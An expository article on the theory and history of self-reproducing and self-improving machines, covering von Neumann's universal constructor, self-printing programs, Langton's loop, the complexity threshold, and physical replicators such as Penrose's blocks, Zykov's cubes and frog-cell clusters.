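# Self-reproducing and self-improving machines, and how far they are from open-ended autonomy

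## What do self-reproduction, self-improvement and open-ended autonomy mean?

A self-reproducing machine builds working copies of itself, and a self-improving machine gets better at some task through its own activity. People have designed machines of both kinds since the 1940s, a few in hardware and many more as computer programs. Norbert Wiener brought the two subjects together in "On Learning and Self-Reproducing Machines", a chapter he added to the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics* (1948), a founding book on control and communication in animals and machines.

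Wiener paired learning with reproduction because he saw both as ways of adjusting to an environment. An animal that learns changes during its lifetime in response to what happens to it. A species can adjust even if no individual learns anything, provided that there is heritable variation, meaning that offspring differ from their parents in ways they can pass on. Natural selection then keeps the variants that do well. Wiener called the change within a lifetime ontogenetic learning and the change across generations phylogenetic learning. Birds rely mostly on phylogenetic learning. They fly, court and build nests correctly the first time, with little instruction. Humans rely far more on individual learning, and Wiener thought that much of human evolution had gone into making individuals good at it.

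### Self-reproduction

Self-reproduction, sometimes called self-replication, means that a machine makes a working copy of itself that can make further copies. A photocopier doesn't qualify because it copies pages, not photocopiers. Wiener likewise wanted a replica "capable of the same functions", not just a physical likeness.

Crystals are a problem for any definition of this sort. In lectures at Illinois in 1949, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann remarked that a growing crystal reproduces itself on any naive definition, yet nobody is willing to call it self-reproducing. He therefore added a requirement that the system be able to undergo mutations that its offspring inherit. Von Neumann's own design for a self-reproducing automaton meets this requirement because it works from a description, a stored set of instructions that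 the machine both carries out and copies into its offspring. A random change to the description will most probably leave the offspring sterile, but if the change falls in a part that copying does not need, the offspring will be different and pass the difference on. A crystal repeats one arrangement in layers and has no such description to alter. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024), a review of copying patterns in simulated grid worlds, gives another reason to treat crystals as a borderline case, which is that they grow regularly, without any discernible individuals.

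A machine that never made a copying error could still pass von Neumann's test, because the test requires only that a change to the machine's description would appear in its descendants. This matters because many engineers want self-reproducing machines that do not evolve. In *Self-Reproducing Machines*, the opening chapter of their history of the subject, Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin point out that people who plan self-copying factories usually regard evolution as a danger to prevent, while researchers in artificial life (the study of lifelike systems in software and hardware) are looking for it.

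### What the surroundings supply

Every self-reproducing system needs both a suitable structure and a suitable environment. Taylor and Dorin describe a trade-off between the two in their closing chapter, *The Next Evolution*. A machine has to be more complex if it controls more of the process itself instead of leaving it to its surroundings, but it might then be able to reproduce in a wider range of environments.

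An early experiment by Nils Aall Barricelli, described in Taylor and Dorin's *From Idea to Reality*, shows how simple a reproducer can be. Barricelli drew a row of squares on graph paper, some empty and some holding a small whole number. At each step, the number *n* also appeared *n* squares away, to one side if positive and to the other if negative. A 3 put another 3 three squares away, and both then did the same. The reproducer is a single integer because the rule of its world does all the copying. Von Neumann's automaton has hundreds of thousands of parts and directs its own construction, but even it doesn't have to find or make its materials.

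Wiener's scheme for a self-reproducing machine also relied heavily on outside help. It uses an electronic device whose output depends on its past input, and a "white box", an assembly of known circuits with adjustable strengths. Both receive the same random noise, and their outputs are multiplied together and averaged over time. The averages give the strengths at which the white box behaves like the original, and further circuitry can transfer those settings automatically. The white box becomes a functional copy, but the original device doesn't build any of it, and somebody has to supply the blank white box and connect it.

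Engineers use the term closure for the degree to which a self-reproducing machine supplies its own needs. Production closure is the share of its components that it makes, and material closure is the share of its raw materials that it gathers.

If relying on designers and surroundings meant that these machines did not really reproduce, then no living thing would reproduce either, because all living things depend on things they do not make. Humans, for example, cannot make their own vitamin C. Wiener compared his white box to a virus, which makes more virus out of the tissues and juices of its host, though he claimed only a philosophical similarity. Von Neumann observed that a gene has its effect only inside another organism, so it need not hold a complete description of what will happen, just a few cues.

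Copiers still differ in how much of the know-how for reproduction they contain. Von Neumann warned that choosing elementary parts that are too large and too capable defines the problem away, because the parts already do what the theory was supposed to explain. Taylor and Dorin quote the author William Poundstone, who similarly holds that the know-how should be in the machine and not in its raw materials. They add that mutation can alter know-how stored in the machine but not the laws of the machine's world, so a reproducer that relies on those laws for nearly everything gives selection little to act on. Barricelli recognised this limit in his reproducing numbers, which he realised would never become more than numbers.

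### Four degrees of self-improvement

Self-improvement is a rise in a system's performance caused by the system's own activity. A phone that speeds up because of a manufacturer's update doesn't qualify, because the manufacturer caused the improvement. Self-improvement also requires an evaluator, which is a standard for judging whether one version is better than another. The evaluator can be the rules of a game, a set of software tests, a benchmark, or survival.

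Self-improving systems differ in what they change. A home baker who lowers the oven by ten degrees after burning a crust is adjusting a parameter and leaving the recipe as it was. The game-playing machines that Wiener described also adjust parameters. Such a machine scores a position by adding up weighted features, such as the number of pieces and their mobility. Every few games it stops playing, reviews its past games and works out which weights would have done most to produce wins. Wiener distinguished the "first-order programming" that picks the moves from the "second-order programming" that sets the weights, and he reported that a checkers program of this type could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours. The program did not change the features or the reweighting method, which people had written.

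If the baker next replaces the quick rise in her recipe with a night in the fridge, she has changed her procedure, much as a program does when it rewrites part of its own code. The line between a parameter and a procedure is not sharp. Wiener claimed that his white box could take on the behaviour of any device in a very broad class through its adjustable strengths alone, so a system with enough numbers to adjust may reach more new behaviour than one that edits a few lines of code. It is therefore more useful to judge a change by the range of behaviour it can reach than by whether it alters a parameter or a procedure.

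The procedure for making changes can also be improved. Suppose the baker has been changing several things at once and relying on her memory of the last loaf. She now changes one thing at a time and keeps notes. This doesn't improve today's bread, but she will choose later changes better. Wiener's remark about human evolution gives a natural example, in which selection improves the ability to learn.

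The last degree is compounding, in which each round of improvement makes later rounds more productive. The baker sees from her notebook that she can learn as much from small test rolls as from full loaves. She can now run four trials a week instead of one, and through some of the extra trials she finds even faster ways to test.

Recursive self-improvement, in which the improved version carries out the next round of improvement, does not necessarily compound. Taylor and Dorin describe it as a possible succession of ever more intelligent machines, each designed by its predecessor. How far such a succession gets depends on how much each round adds. Suppose the first round adds 10 points on some scale and every later round adds *r* times as much as the round before. With *r* = 0.5, the total gain never reaches 20 points, even if the machine does all the work itself. With *r* = 1, the machine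 gains 100 points after ten rounds, but the gains don't compound because each round adds the same amount. With *r* = 1.2, it gains about 260 points after ten rounds. No real system will keep *r* constant, and the scale also matters, because gains on a test with a maximum score of 100 must eventually shrink whatever the machine does.

### Open-endedness and autonomy

Open-endedness is the continued production of new and sometimes more complex things with no built-in stopping point. A system can improve for a long time without being open-ended if its improvement has a known limit, such as perfect play in a simple game. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Taylor, 2015) lists five conditions for open-endedness and uses an informal working definition, "evolutionary dynamics in which new, surprising, and sometimes more complex organisms continue to appear."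 This definition covers only evolving systems and doesn't specify who must be surprised.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, drop the restriction to evolution and bring in an explicit observer. The system turns out a sequence of artifacts, which might be designs, programs or successive versions of a game player. The observer studies the first *t* of them and tries to predict a later one, number *T*. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the error of that prediction and $\mathbb{E}$ for its average over chance. The system is open-ended for this observer if two conditions hold:

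- Novelty: for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later *T′* with $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$. However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict is on its way.
- Learnability: whenever $t < t' < T$, $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$. Having seen more of the past always helps in predicting what comes next.

Both novelty and learnability are needed to rule out noise. A television showing uniform static is learnable, but it stops being novel once the observer has worked out the statistics. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new patterns, each one may be novel, but earlier patterns don't help the observer predict the next, so learnability fails.

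Whether a system is open-ended depends just as much on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse may find the designs novel but cannot learn from them, while a superintelligent alien may understand every one and find none of them new. A student of aerospace engineering finds them novel and can learn from them, so the system is open-ended only for the student. The observer also decides what counts as interesting by choosing which errors to measure. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to make that choice without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise, an observer could find almost anything open-ended.

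They also allow for systems that are open-ended only for a time. Their example is AdA, an agent that practised on tasks drawn from about 25 billion variants in a simulated 3D world. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, because both the task space and the agent's neural network had limits, so they call it finitely open-ended with a horizon of about a month. I don't think anyone could establish by observation that a system is infinitely open-ended, because observation can only show that it has kept producing novelty so far.

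Autonomy is the degree to which a system supplies its own goals, evaluator, resources and repairs instead of receiving them from people. A design program might produce new designs that please engineers for decades while its owners choose the problems, pay for the electricity and fix the computers. A machine that lived off sunlight and rock and made identical copies of itself would need very little from people but would produce nothing new. Open-ended autonomy requires a system to keep producing novelty while also providing for itself. Taylor and Dorin suggest one way this might happen, since natural selection among self-reproducing machines could give rise to goals that no designer had set.

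### Four questions to put to a machine

Because these properties come apart so easily, it helps to put the same questions to every machine that supposedly copies or improves itself.

1. What does it copy or change? With a language model, for instance, this could be the weights (the numbers that training sets) or the harness, the code around the model that controls its prompts, tools, memory and search.
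2. What stays fixed?
3. Who supplies the resources and the evaluator?
4. Do the gains continue?

A self-tuning thermostat improves itself by adjusting a parameter, but it does not reproduce and is nowhere near open-ended or autonomous. Its owner wants the house at 20 degrees by seven in the morning. On the first day the thermostat starts the boiler at half past six, and the house reaches 20 degrees at twenty past seven. The next day it starts the boiler twenty minutes earlier, and it keeps correcting the start time until the house is warm at seven. It changes only one number, how long before seven the boiler starts. The temperature sensor, the target and the correction rule all stay fixed. The owner supplies the evaluator by choosing the temperature and the hour, and also pays for the fuel and repairs. The gains stop within days, as soon as the error is close to zero. When winter comes the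 thermostat will start the boiler earlier again, but this only restores its previous performance.

In the homeostat, a machine by the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, the internal organization could change, not just a setting. An introduction to his paper *Principles of the self-organizing system* describes a machine with a few essential variables that needed to stay within a safe range. When they left that range, a higher level of the machine reset the connections of the lower level at random. The homeostat survived if the new arrangement worked and failed otherwise. But the safe range and the resetting mechanism stayed fixed, and nothing drove further resetting once the variables were back within range. Ashby rejected the idea that a machine could change its own organization by itself.

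## What must a machine contain to build a copy of itself?

A machine that builds its own copy from a plan seems to face an endless task. If the plan is part of the machine, a complete plan must include a plan of itself, which must include another, and so on. Von Neumann met this problem in numerical form in the grid world he eventually chose for his design. Suppose a machine fits into a rectangle of *N* cells. Its description is a row of cells that lists the state of every cell in the rectangle, plus six numbers for the rectangle's size and position, with a punctuation mark after each entry. The row needs at least 2*N* + 12 cells, over twice as many as the rectangle has, so it cannot fit inside the machine.

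A machine might be able to copy itself without a plan by examining itself instead. Von Neumann considered a machine tool that surveys any object, lists its parts and connections, and builds another from the list. Such a tool could then copy itself. But examining a working machine can change it. In the grid world, the only way to find out a cell's state is to send it a pulse and watch what happens, and the pulse may set off other parts of the machine and alter the part being inspected. A stored description avoids this problem because it stays the same when the machine reads it. Von Neumann also suspected that copying without a description would lead to logical paradoxes, but Ibáñez and colleagues later published a way to do it in *Self-Inspection-Based Reproduction in Cellular Automata* (1995). Von Neumann's own solution, which keeps the description, turned out to be much closer to what living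 cells do.

### A constructor, a copier and a controller

Von Neumann presented the solution at a symposium in Pasadena on 20 September 1948 and published the lecture as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. The solution consists of three machines and a description. Φ(X) denotes the description of any machine X.

- A is a universal constructor. Given Φ(X), it collects parts from its surroundings and builds X, using up the description as it goes.
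- B is a copier. Given any description, it uses up the original and makes two copies, without acting on what the description specifies.
- C is a controller. It runs B, then runs A, then joins the new machine to a description and cuts both loose.

Now let X be the combination A + B + C. One full cycle goes like this:

1. The parent starts with its own description attached: (A + B + C) + Φ(A + B + C).
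2. C runs B, which leaves two descriptions: (A + B + C) + Φ(A + B + C) + Φ(A + B + C).
3. C runs A, which turns one description into a machine: (A + B + C) + (A + B + C) + Φ(A + B + C).
4. C attaches the remaining description to the new machine and releases it. The offspring is now (A + B + C) + Φ(A + B + C), exactly what the parent was in step 1.

In this version, the parent gives away its only description, so it can't reproduce again. An extra copy solves this. In *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* (Rocha, 2025), the copier makes three copies. The constructor uses one, the offspring gets one and the parent keeps one.

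The regress disappears because Φ(A + B + C) describes only the three machines. It doesn't need to describe itself, since the copier, not the constructor, supplies the offspring's description. Von Neumann also showed that the argument isn't circular. He specified A, B and C so that they work for any X, and only afterwards chose an X that contains them. None of the three can reproduce alone. A builds machines from descriptions, B copies descriptions, and C only switches the other two on and joins what they produce.

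In von Neumann's scheme, machine A interprets the description as instructions, while machine B copies it as a string of marks. Rocha points out that cells divide the work similarly: ribosomes translate genetic information into proteins, and polymerases duplicate the DNA without translating it. Von Neumann proposed the scheme after the 1944 experiments that identified DNA as the carrier of heredity, but five years before Watson and Crick published its structure. The separation wasn't obvious at the time. In *What is Life?* (1944), the physicist Erwin Schrödinger had described chromosomes as both the architect's plan and the builder's craft. The biologist Sydney Brenner later called this a mistake, since chromosomes hold the plan but other machinery has to carry it out.

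### The same trick in two lines of code

Programmers use von Neumann's device to write programs that print their own text. Here is one in the language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores text under the name `s`. In that text, `%r` marks a slot for a quoted value, `\n` starts a new line and `%%` stands for a single percent sign. The second line fills the slot in `s` with a quoted copy of `s` and prints the result, which is the whole program. Python therefore uses the text in `s` twice, as a template that determines what it prints and as a plain quotation that fills the slot. Without the slot, the programmer would have to write a quotation that contained itself, and the regress would return.

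The logician Stephen Kleene had proved a general result of this kind in 1938, ten years before von Neumann's lecture. His recursion theorem concerns procedures that take the text of a program as input, for example by printing it, measuring it or searching it for errors. For any such procedure, there is a program that does to its own text whatever the procedure would do to it. A small change to the example gives a program that measures itself:

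```
s = 's = %r\nprint(len(s %% s))'
print(len(s % s))
```

The program reconstructs its full text as before, but then counts the characters instead of printing them. It prints 50, which is correct if the line break is included. Kleene's theorem guarantees that a program can have complete access to its own code without infinite regress. The Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the change is an improvement, also requires this access.

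The theorem is about texts, however, and a text does nothing until a computer runs it. The two-line program can be short because Python supplies the constructor and the copier, and because somebody has to run each copy it prints. Von Neumann wanted a machine that contained its own constructor and copier and started its own offspring.

### An extra machine, and which changes the offspring inherit

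A machine that only makes copies of itself isn't much use, and von Neumann wanted automata that could do hard computational work. He therefore added a machine D, which can be anything the constructor can build. If the parent is A + B + C and carries the description Φ(A + B + C + D), the offspring is A + B + C + D with the same description. Besides reproducing, the offspring can do whatever D does, which its parent could not.

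Here a machine already builds something more complicated than itself, though this is a modest case because somebody had to write D into the description. But a random change in the description can also alter D, say into D′. The offspring then has D′ and passes it on, because A, B and C are unchanged and still carry out reproduction.

A change to the part of the description that specifies A, B or C usually ends the line of descent, because the offspring has a faulty constructor, copier or controller. A fault in the parent's own body usually prevents it from reproducing properly. If it does succeed, the offspring won't inherit the fault, because A builds from the description, not from the parent's body.

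The self-printing program behaves in the same way. Python treats anything after a `#` as a comment and ignores it. If someone adds the comment `# hi` to the end of the second line, the program still works but prints a copy without the comment. If they add it inside the quotation marks instead, at the end of `s`, it appears in the offspring and in every later generation. If they misspell `print` as `prnt` inside the quotation marks, the program runs normally but prints an offspring that crashes.

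Some changes to the description are usually but not always fatal, because the damage depends on the code in which the description is written. Rocha illustrates this with the genetic code, which has 64 three-letter words for only 20 amino acids, so some misreadings make no difference to the protein. An organism could hardly survive a change in the meaning of the words themselves, since it would alter almost every protein at once. This is very likely why the code is nearly the same in all life on Earth. If a universal constructor evolved, its decoder would probably also change very little, while the descriptions it decoded would vary a great deal. The physicist Freeman Dyson, quoted in *From Idea to Reality*, thought the main significance of von Neumann's work was that evolution can go from simple organisms to complex ones by modifying and extending the instructions, without redesigning the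 basic machinery.

Von Neumann left open whether such a lineage would improve. The last of his five questions about automata was whether construction could progress from simpler, less efficient types to more complicated, more efficient ones. He thought the question first needed a clearer formulation, especially of "efficiency". In the terms used here, his machine has heritable variation but no evaluator.

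### Is there a threshold of complexity?

Von Neumann proposed that a machine must exceed a minimum level of complication to build others as complicated as itself or more so. Below that level, it can build only simpler machines. Above it, in the right arrangement, the process could become "explosive". His proposal reconciled two seemingly obvious observations that contradict each other. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, and in general a machine that makes another needs both a full description of it and the equipment to follow that description, which suggests that every generation must be simpler than the last. Yet organisms have produced descendants far more elaborate than themselves. He guessed that the minimum would run into millions of parts, if the parts came in one or two dozen simple kinds.

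The design with A, B, C and D supports half of this proposal by showing that decline from parent to offspring is not a general law. It doesn't show that there is a minimum, because a smaller machine might also suffice. *On the Seeding of Self-Reproducing Systems* (Menezes and Kabamba, 2008) points out that von Neumann defined neither complexity nor degeneracy and never calculated the threshold. The claim would be false if it were about copying alone, because Barricelli's integers copied themselves and had no internal parts. Rocha reads the threshold as a requirement for evolution, the least a machine needs for its descendants to become more complex without limit. This reading fits von Neumann's lectures much better, but it makes the claim harder to prove.

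Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy (2011), in *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems*, proved a threshold theorem for a quantity they call generation rank. Menezes and Kabamba set out the definitions. When a machine *x* from a set *M* works on a resource *r* from a set *R*, the outcome is *G*(*x*, *r*), which may or may not be another machine. Let $M_0$ be all the machines in *M*, and let $M_{i+1}$ be those that can produce some machine in $M_i$. Each set lies inside the one before. A machine that belongs to $M_i$ but not to $M_{i+1}$ has generation rank *i*.

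The rank counts how many further generations of machines a machine can lead to. For example, a workshop might have five machines. The hook can make no machines, so its rank is 0. The drill can make only the hook and has rank 1, and the press can make only the drill and has rank 2. The other two are robot arms of different types that can each build the other. They belong to every one of the sets because they can lead to new generations indefinitely. The sets stop shrinking at $M_3$, which contains only the two arms, and under the theory, both have the full rank of 3.

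By the theorem, a machine can have offspring of rank no lower than its own if and only if its rank reaches a threshold, which for a system of this kind is the full rank. In the workshop, only the arms reach it. The press and the drill can each make only things of lower rank than themselves. Lost rank cannot be regained, so if an arm made a hook instead of another arm, nothing descended from that hook could be an arm.

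This makes one of von Neumann's vague ideas exact, but rank measures only the capacity to have further descendants, so a machine that only copies itself has full rank. The theorem does not establish whether the descendants become more complicated, which was the "explosive" half of his claim. Nor does it set a universal minimum number of parts, because the threshold depends on which machines and resources are in the system. Kabamba and colleagues also derive the minimum information needed to specify a machine whose descendants will not degenerate, and the minimum length of its description in a given language.

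They also give a physical reason for degeneration that von Neumann's argument didn't include. They simulated a flat robot arm with two joints that assembles another arm from its components. Reproduction counted as successful if every component was within a set tolerance. Even though the arm had a complete plan, the way it moves meant that small placement errors could grow from one generation to the next, until an arm was too inaccurate to build a working successor. Adding sensors and feedback to correct these errors stopped the decline. The calculated thresholds agreed with the simulation both with and without feedback.

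### Offspring that prove more than their parents

The logician John Myhill showed in *The Abstract Theory of Self-Reproduction* (1964) that a theorem-proving machine can produce an offspring that proves everything its parent can and more, and that this improvement can continue through endless generations.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem provides a way to build such a sequence. A consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. In the sequence, each machine builds an offspring with the same axioms plus one more, which states that the parent's axioms are consistent. If the original axioms are true, all the additions are true too, and each offspring can prove at least one statement that its parent could not. Because the rule for writing the next axiom is always the same, a finite description can hold directions for infinitely many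 generations, and only a counter needs to change from one to the next.

The sequence shows that a machine can build something stronger than itself, at least for this meaning of "stronger". But it leaves out nearly everything that makes improvement difficult in practice. The designer built the whole series of improvements into the first machine, with no mutation, selection or testing of the results. Each generation gains by the same rule as the last, so the gains don't compound. The added theorems are mostly of interest to logicians, and a machine with more of them is not necessarily better at designing machines. Someone outside the sequence also has to trust the axioms, because no machine in it can prove from its own axioms that its offspring's axioms are consistent. If the first axioms are false, a descendant may prove contradictions.

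### From floating parts to a grid of cells

Von Neumann's first model had parts that moved. *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (Burks, 1969) describes an infinite lake with switches, girders, sensors, artificial hands, and cutting and welding elements drifting at random on its surface. A machine floats among them, waits for the part it needs, recognises it by touch and welds it into place. The description is stored on a tape made of girders joined in a zigzag chain. An extra girder sticking out at a joint means 1, and a bare joint means 0.

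Writing exact rules for all this bumping and grasping was difficult, and Burks doubts that it would have been worthwhile, because the motion was too crude to teach anybody about physics or chemistry and had little bearing on the logic. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested using a cellular automaton instead, a grid of cells that all change state together in steps, by a fixed rule that depends only on a cell's own state and those of its neighbours. A machine in this grid is a pattern of cell states, and building one means putting a region of blank cells into the right states.

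Von Neumann's version has square cells, with four neighbours each and 29 possible states:

- One state is blank.
- Sixteen states work as wiring. There are two types of wire, ordinary and special, each of which can point in four directions and be either quiet or carrying a pulse.
- Four states belong to the junction, which passes on a pulse only if all the wires that lead into it deliver one together. It also delays pulses and splits them between several wires.
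- Eight are temporary states, which a blank cell passes through on its way to becoming a wire or a junction.

The temporary states make construction possible. A wire that leads to a blank cell can send it a coded series of pulses, and the code determines what the cell becomes. Pulses from a special wire can also turn ordinary wires and junctions blank again, while pulses from an ordinary wire can erase special wires. By building and erasing cells at the tip of an arm, a machine can extend the arm into empty space, build something there row by row, and pull the arm back.

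According to *From Idea to Reality*, a single machine of von Neumann's full design, with its tape, needs about 200,000 cells, and simulating one reproduction takes at least twice that. No computer of the 1950s could run that simulation. Von Neumann died in 1957 with the manuscript unfinished, and Burks edited and completed it for publication in 1966.

Almost thirty years later, in 1994, Umberto Pesavento built the first implementation with Renato Nobili and described it in *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (1995). It is not quite von Neumann's machine, because they added three states to the junction so that signals could cross and a single cell could store one bit. Two wires can't simply cross under the original rule, and von Neumann needed a large apparatus to get around this. The added states and many redesigned organs make the new constructor considerably smaller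 than his.

Pesavento's account also shows how a machine with a single reading head can both copy a description and follow it. The tape is a row of cells in which a wire pointing downward means 1 and a blank cell means 0. The machine reads the tape several times. It first locates the place for the copy and measures the tape's length. Then it makes the copy one bit at a time, writing a wire for every 1 and leaving a blank for every 0. To build the offspring, it reads the tape again, but the memory now collects the bits in groups of five. For example, 11001 moves the building arm to the right, 10101 moves it up, and 11101 sends the pulse that starts the finished machine. Groups with no special meaning specify the state of the next cell. The machine switches between copying the tape and following its instructions solely through a counter that tracks the current phase and opens and closes gates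 in the wiring.

### Smaller copiers that build less

After von Neumann showed that a very large machine could reproduce, other researchers tried to find out how much of it was necessary. In *Cellular Automata* (1968), the computer scientist Edgar Codd reduced the number of states a cell could have from 29 to eight. His machine was still a universal constructor. But the simpler cells made the constructor's structure more complex, as Pesavento notes, and it isn't clear that the total complexity fell.

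Christopher Langton made a far smaller self-copying machine by giving up universality. His loop, from *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata* (1984), also uses cells with eight possible states, but it occupies only 86 cells and produces a copy in 151 steps. It is a small square ring with an arm at one corner. Signals travel round inside the ring, and each one that reaches the base of the arm splits in two, with one continuing round the ring and the other moving out along the arm. At the tip, the signals either lengthen the arm or turn it left. Four passes of the same short sequence produce four equal sides, the arm closes on itself, and the new ring separates with a set of signals already circulating inside.

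The loop still uses its description twice, copying the signals at the base of the arm and executing them at the tip. But it has no constructor that can follow other descriptions, and so no place for a D. Its signals can lengthen an arm and turn a corner, but no signals it could carry would make it build a different machine. A random change to its signals or walls would ordinarily break it, and it has no region where changes could accumulate harmlessly. Langton also designed the rules of the world around this one structure, whereas von Neumann's rules can support any machine that someone can describe.

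Pesavento takes the loop as proof that self-reproduction need not be a special case of universal construction. In the simplest case, then, a machine needs a description of itself, a way to copy that description and a way to carry it out. A universal constructor would let the machine make other things as well, including better versions of itself, but nobody has shown that this requires a universal constructor. A machine that could build a wide but limited range of others might also leave plenty of room for evolution. Living cells seem to be machines of this sort, since they can build only what their proteins allow, not every possible arrangement of atoms.

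### Energy, materials, damage and repair

All of these designs assume an environment that supplies much of what the machine needs. Von Neumann left fuel and energy out of his first model and thought that he might later add a battery to the list of parts. The lake supplied every component ready-made. Building is even easier in the grid, where a few pulses can turn empty space into a working wire, with no material to fetch and no waste to remove. Von Neumann said that by starting from ready-made parts he had set aside half of the problem, possibly the more important half, because he no longer had to explain how real matter could form such parts.

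The lack of any provision for damage is just as serious. Suppose each of the 200,000 cells has a one-in-a-million chance of coming out wrong in the offspring, and any wrong cell is fatal. About 82% of offspring would be sound, but a line in which each parent makes only one offspring would have about a 14% chance of lasting ten generations. The population could survive these losses if parents made several offspring each, but it would still have no defence against damage after birth, because the design includes no system for maintenance or repair.

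Von Neumann estimated that the neurons in a human brain fire about 2 × 10²⁰ times in a 60-year lifetime. If one misfire could be fatal, each neuron would have to be more reliable than he thought any natural or artificial component was. He concluded that an organism must be able to keep working despite errors, by ignoring those that don't matter and isolating or bypassing the parts where they do. Computers of his day, by contrast, stopped at the first fault so that an engineer could find it. His self-reproducing automaton lacks an organism's tolerance for errors and has no engineer to find them.

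Pesavento argues that rigid determinism and a lack of fault tolerance make von Neumann's machines poor models of living beings. Rocha replies that the brittleness comes from the cellular automaton implementation, not from the scheme of A, B, C and D, which living cells carry out quite robustly. He is right that the scheme doesn't require brittle parts, but the redundancy he recommends would have to come from outside it.

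Von Neumann planned to approach the harder problems in stages, with one model whose neuron-like parts tire, another that changes continuously instead of in separate steps, and a third in which events happen only with some probability. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports that he left all three largely unexplored and described the machine on the lake only very informally. Most of his successors stayed with the grid. J. Storrs Hall, who designs molecular-scale factories, found plenty of cellular designs but a "really remarkable lack" of even one detailed design with moving parts. He thought the cellular designs left out too many of the problems of real construction to be of direct use to anyone building such a machine.

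## How much of themselves have physical machines been able to make?

Builders of physical self-copying machines have mostly avoided the hard part, making the components, by starting with nearly finished ones. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) gives the extreme case, a robot that makes a second robot just by inserting a fuse into one that is otherwise complete. The opposite extreme would be a machine that needed only sunlight and rock. Engineers have proposed such machines since the 1950s but have not built one, and every machine that has copied itself used components it could not have made.

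### Wooden blocks and model trains

The geneticist Lionel Penrose built some of the first physical self-copying machines between 1957 and 1959, out of wood. *From Idea to Reality* describes the simplest, which has two kinds of block, A and B, in a channel too low for them to pass one another. Shaking the channel knocks the loose blocks together, but they don't join unless someone first adds an A and a B that are already hooked together. This pair turns the blocks that bump into it so that they can hook together too, and more pairs form.

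The blocks can join as A-B or as B-A, and a seed of either kind produces only its own kind, so the pair passes on only one bit of information. Penrose later made chains that could be any length and copied themselves somewhat as DNA does, with each unit lining up a matching one. A long chain can carry a lot of information, and he discussed how that information might affect what the chain did. Without such an effect, no chain has an advantage over another, so selection can't improve them.

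The seed does very little in these models. The shaking supplies the energy, the channel keeps the blocks in line, and the clever part of the design is the hooks that Penrose carved.

Homer Jacobson, a chemistry professor in New York, used a model railway to demonstrate self-reproduction (1958). Two types of self-propelled car ran round an oval track with sidings. Type A cars carried the assembly instructions, in machinery inspired by punch cards. Type B cars could sense what was passing and switch the points. The process started with an A car coupled to a B car on a siding. This pair picked out one A and one B as they came past and switched the points to send them into the next siding, where they formed a second pair.

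The seed didn't copy its instructions, because every A car already had them. A change to the seed's instructions would not have reached its offspring, so there was no heritable variation. Jacobson sketched a version that copied the card, and others that laid their own sidings or recycled the cars of dead pairs, but he didn't build them. He wrote that living beings "are complex assemblies of simple parts", whereas his models were "simple assemblies of complex parts". He suggested rating such models for elegance, with a higher score for simpler parts and simpler surroundings, and on that scale Penrose's blocks would score much higher than the trains.

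### Robot modules and frog cells

In later experiments robots took over the assembly, but people still made the parts. *RepRap*, by Jones, Haufe and colleagues, describes two examples. In 2002, Matt Moses designed a manipulator made from sixteen types of snap-together part. Given enough parts, it could build a copy of itself, but its frame wasn't stiff enough and it needed help to finish. In 2003, Suthakorn and colleagues built a robot that assembled a replica in 135 seconds, but the replica arrived as a small set of ready-made subsystems and the set-up included three assembly stations.

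Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University built a self-reproducing machine from identical modules (*Nature*, 2005). Each module is a 10-centimetre cube with electromagnets on its faces, cut diagonally into two halves that swivel against each other. A tower of four cubes built a second four-cube tower in about two and a half minutes by bending over, picking up loose cubes and stacking them. People supplied new cubes at fixed pick-up points throughout. Every cube already held the complete program for reproduction, so the tower, like Jacobson's seed, did not have to copy any instructions.

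In *Kinematic Self-Replication in Reconfigurable Organisms* (2021), Sam Kriegman and colleagues took cells from frog embryos and let them form clusters of about 3,000, which swim by beating tiny hairs on their surface. In a dish of loose frog cells, the clusters swept the cells into piles, and the larger piles developed into new clusters that could do the same. The process usually stopped after one or two generations because the offspring became too small to gather large enough piles. A computer search through simulated shapes then found a C-shaped parent that gathered cells better, which extended the line to as many as four generations. But the offspring of C-shaped parents were round, so they did not inherit the improvement. The experimenters also had to supply fresh cells for each generation, and a single frog cell is far more complex than the process of gathering cells into piles.

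In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) built robots that grow by adding parts to themselves. Each module is a motorised bar that extends from 28 to 43 centimetres and has magnetic connectors at its ends. A single bar can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main demonstration, three bars joined into a triangle and three more into a three-pointed star. These then merged into a flat shape, which crawled off a ledge and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar as a walking stick, which let it crawl about two-thirds faster down a 10-degree slope. The triangle could steer, unlike a single bar, but on the same slope it covered only about a quarter of the distance that a single bar did in the same time.

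A person at a keyboard controlled the bars in all the physical experiments. Folding the tetrahedron took many attempts, as the operator learned the controls and the team flattened the carpet and moved the obstacle that the structure leaned on. To see how often the shapes would form without guidance, Wyder and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations of 20 minutes each with random commands. The flat shape formed in 44.3% of them and the tetrahedron in none. The team still concludes that the bars could grow by themselves even if they acted at random, given more runs and more time. The simulations give little support for this, because zero successes in 2,000 runs suggests that the chance per run is below about 0.15%, and it could be far lower.

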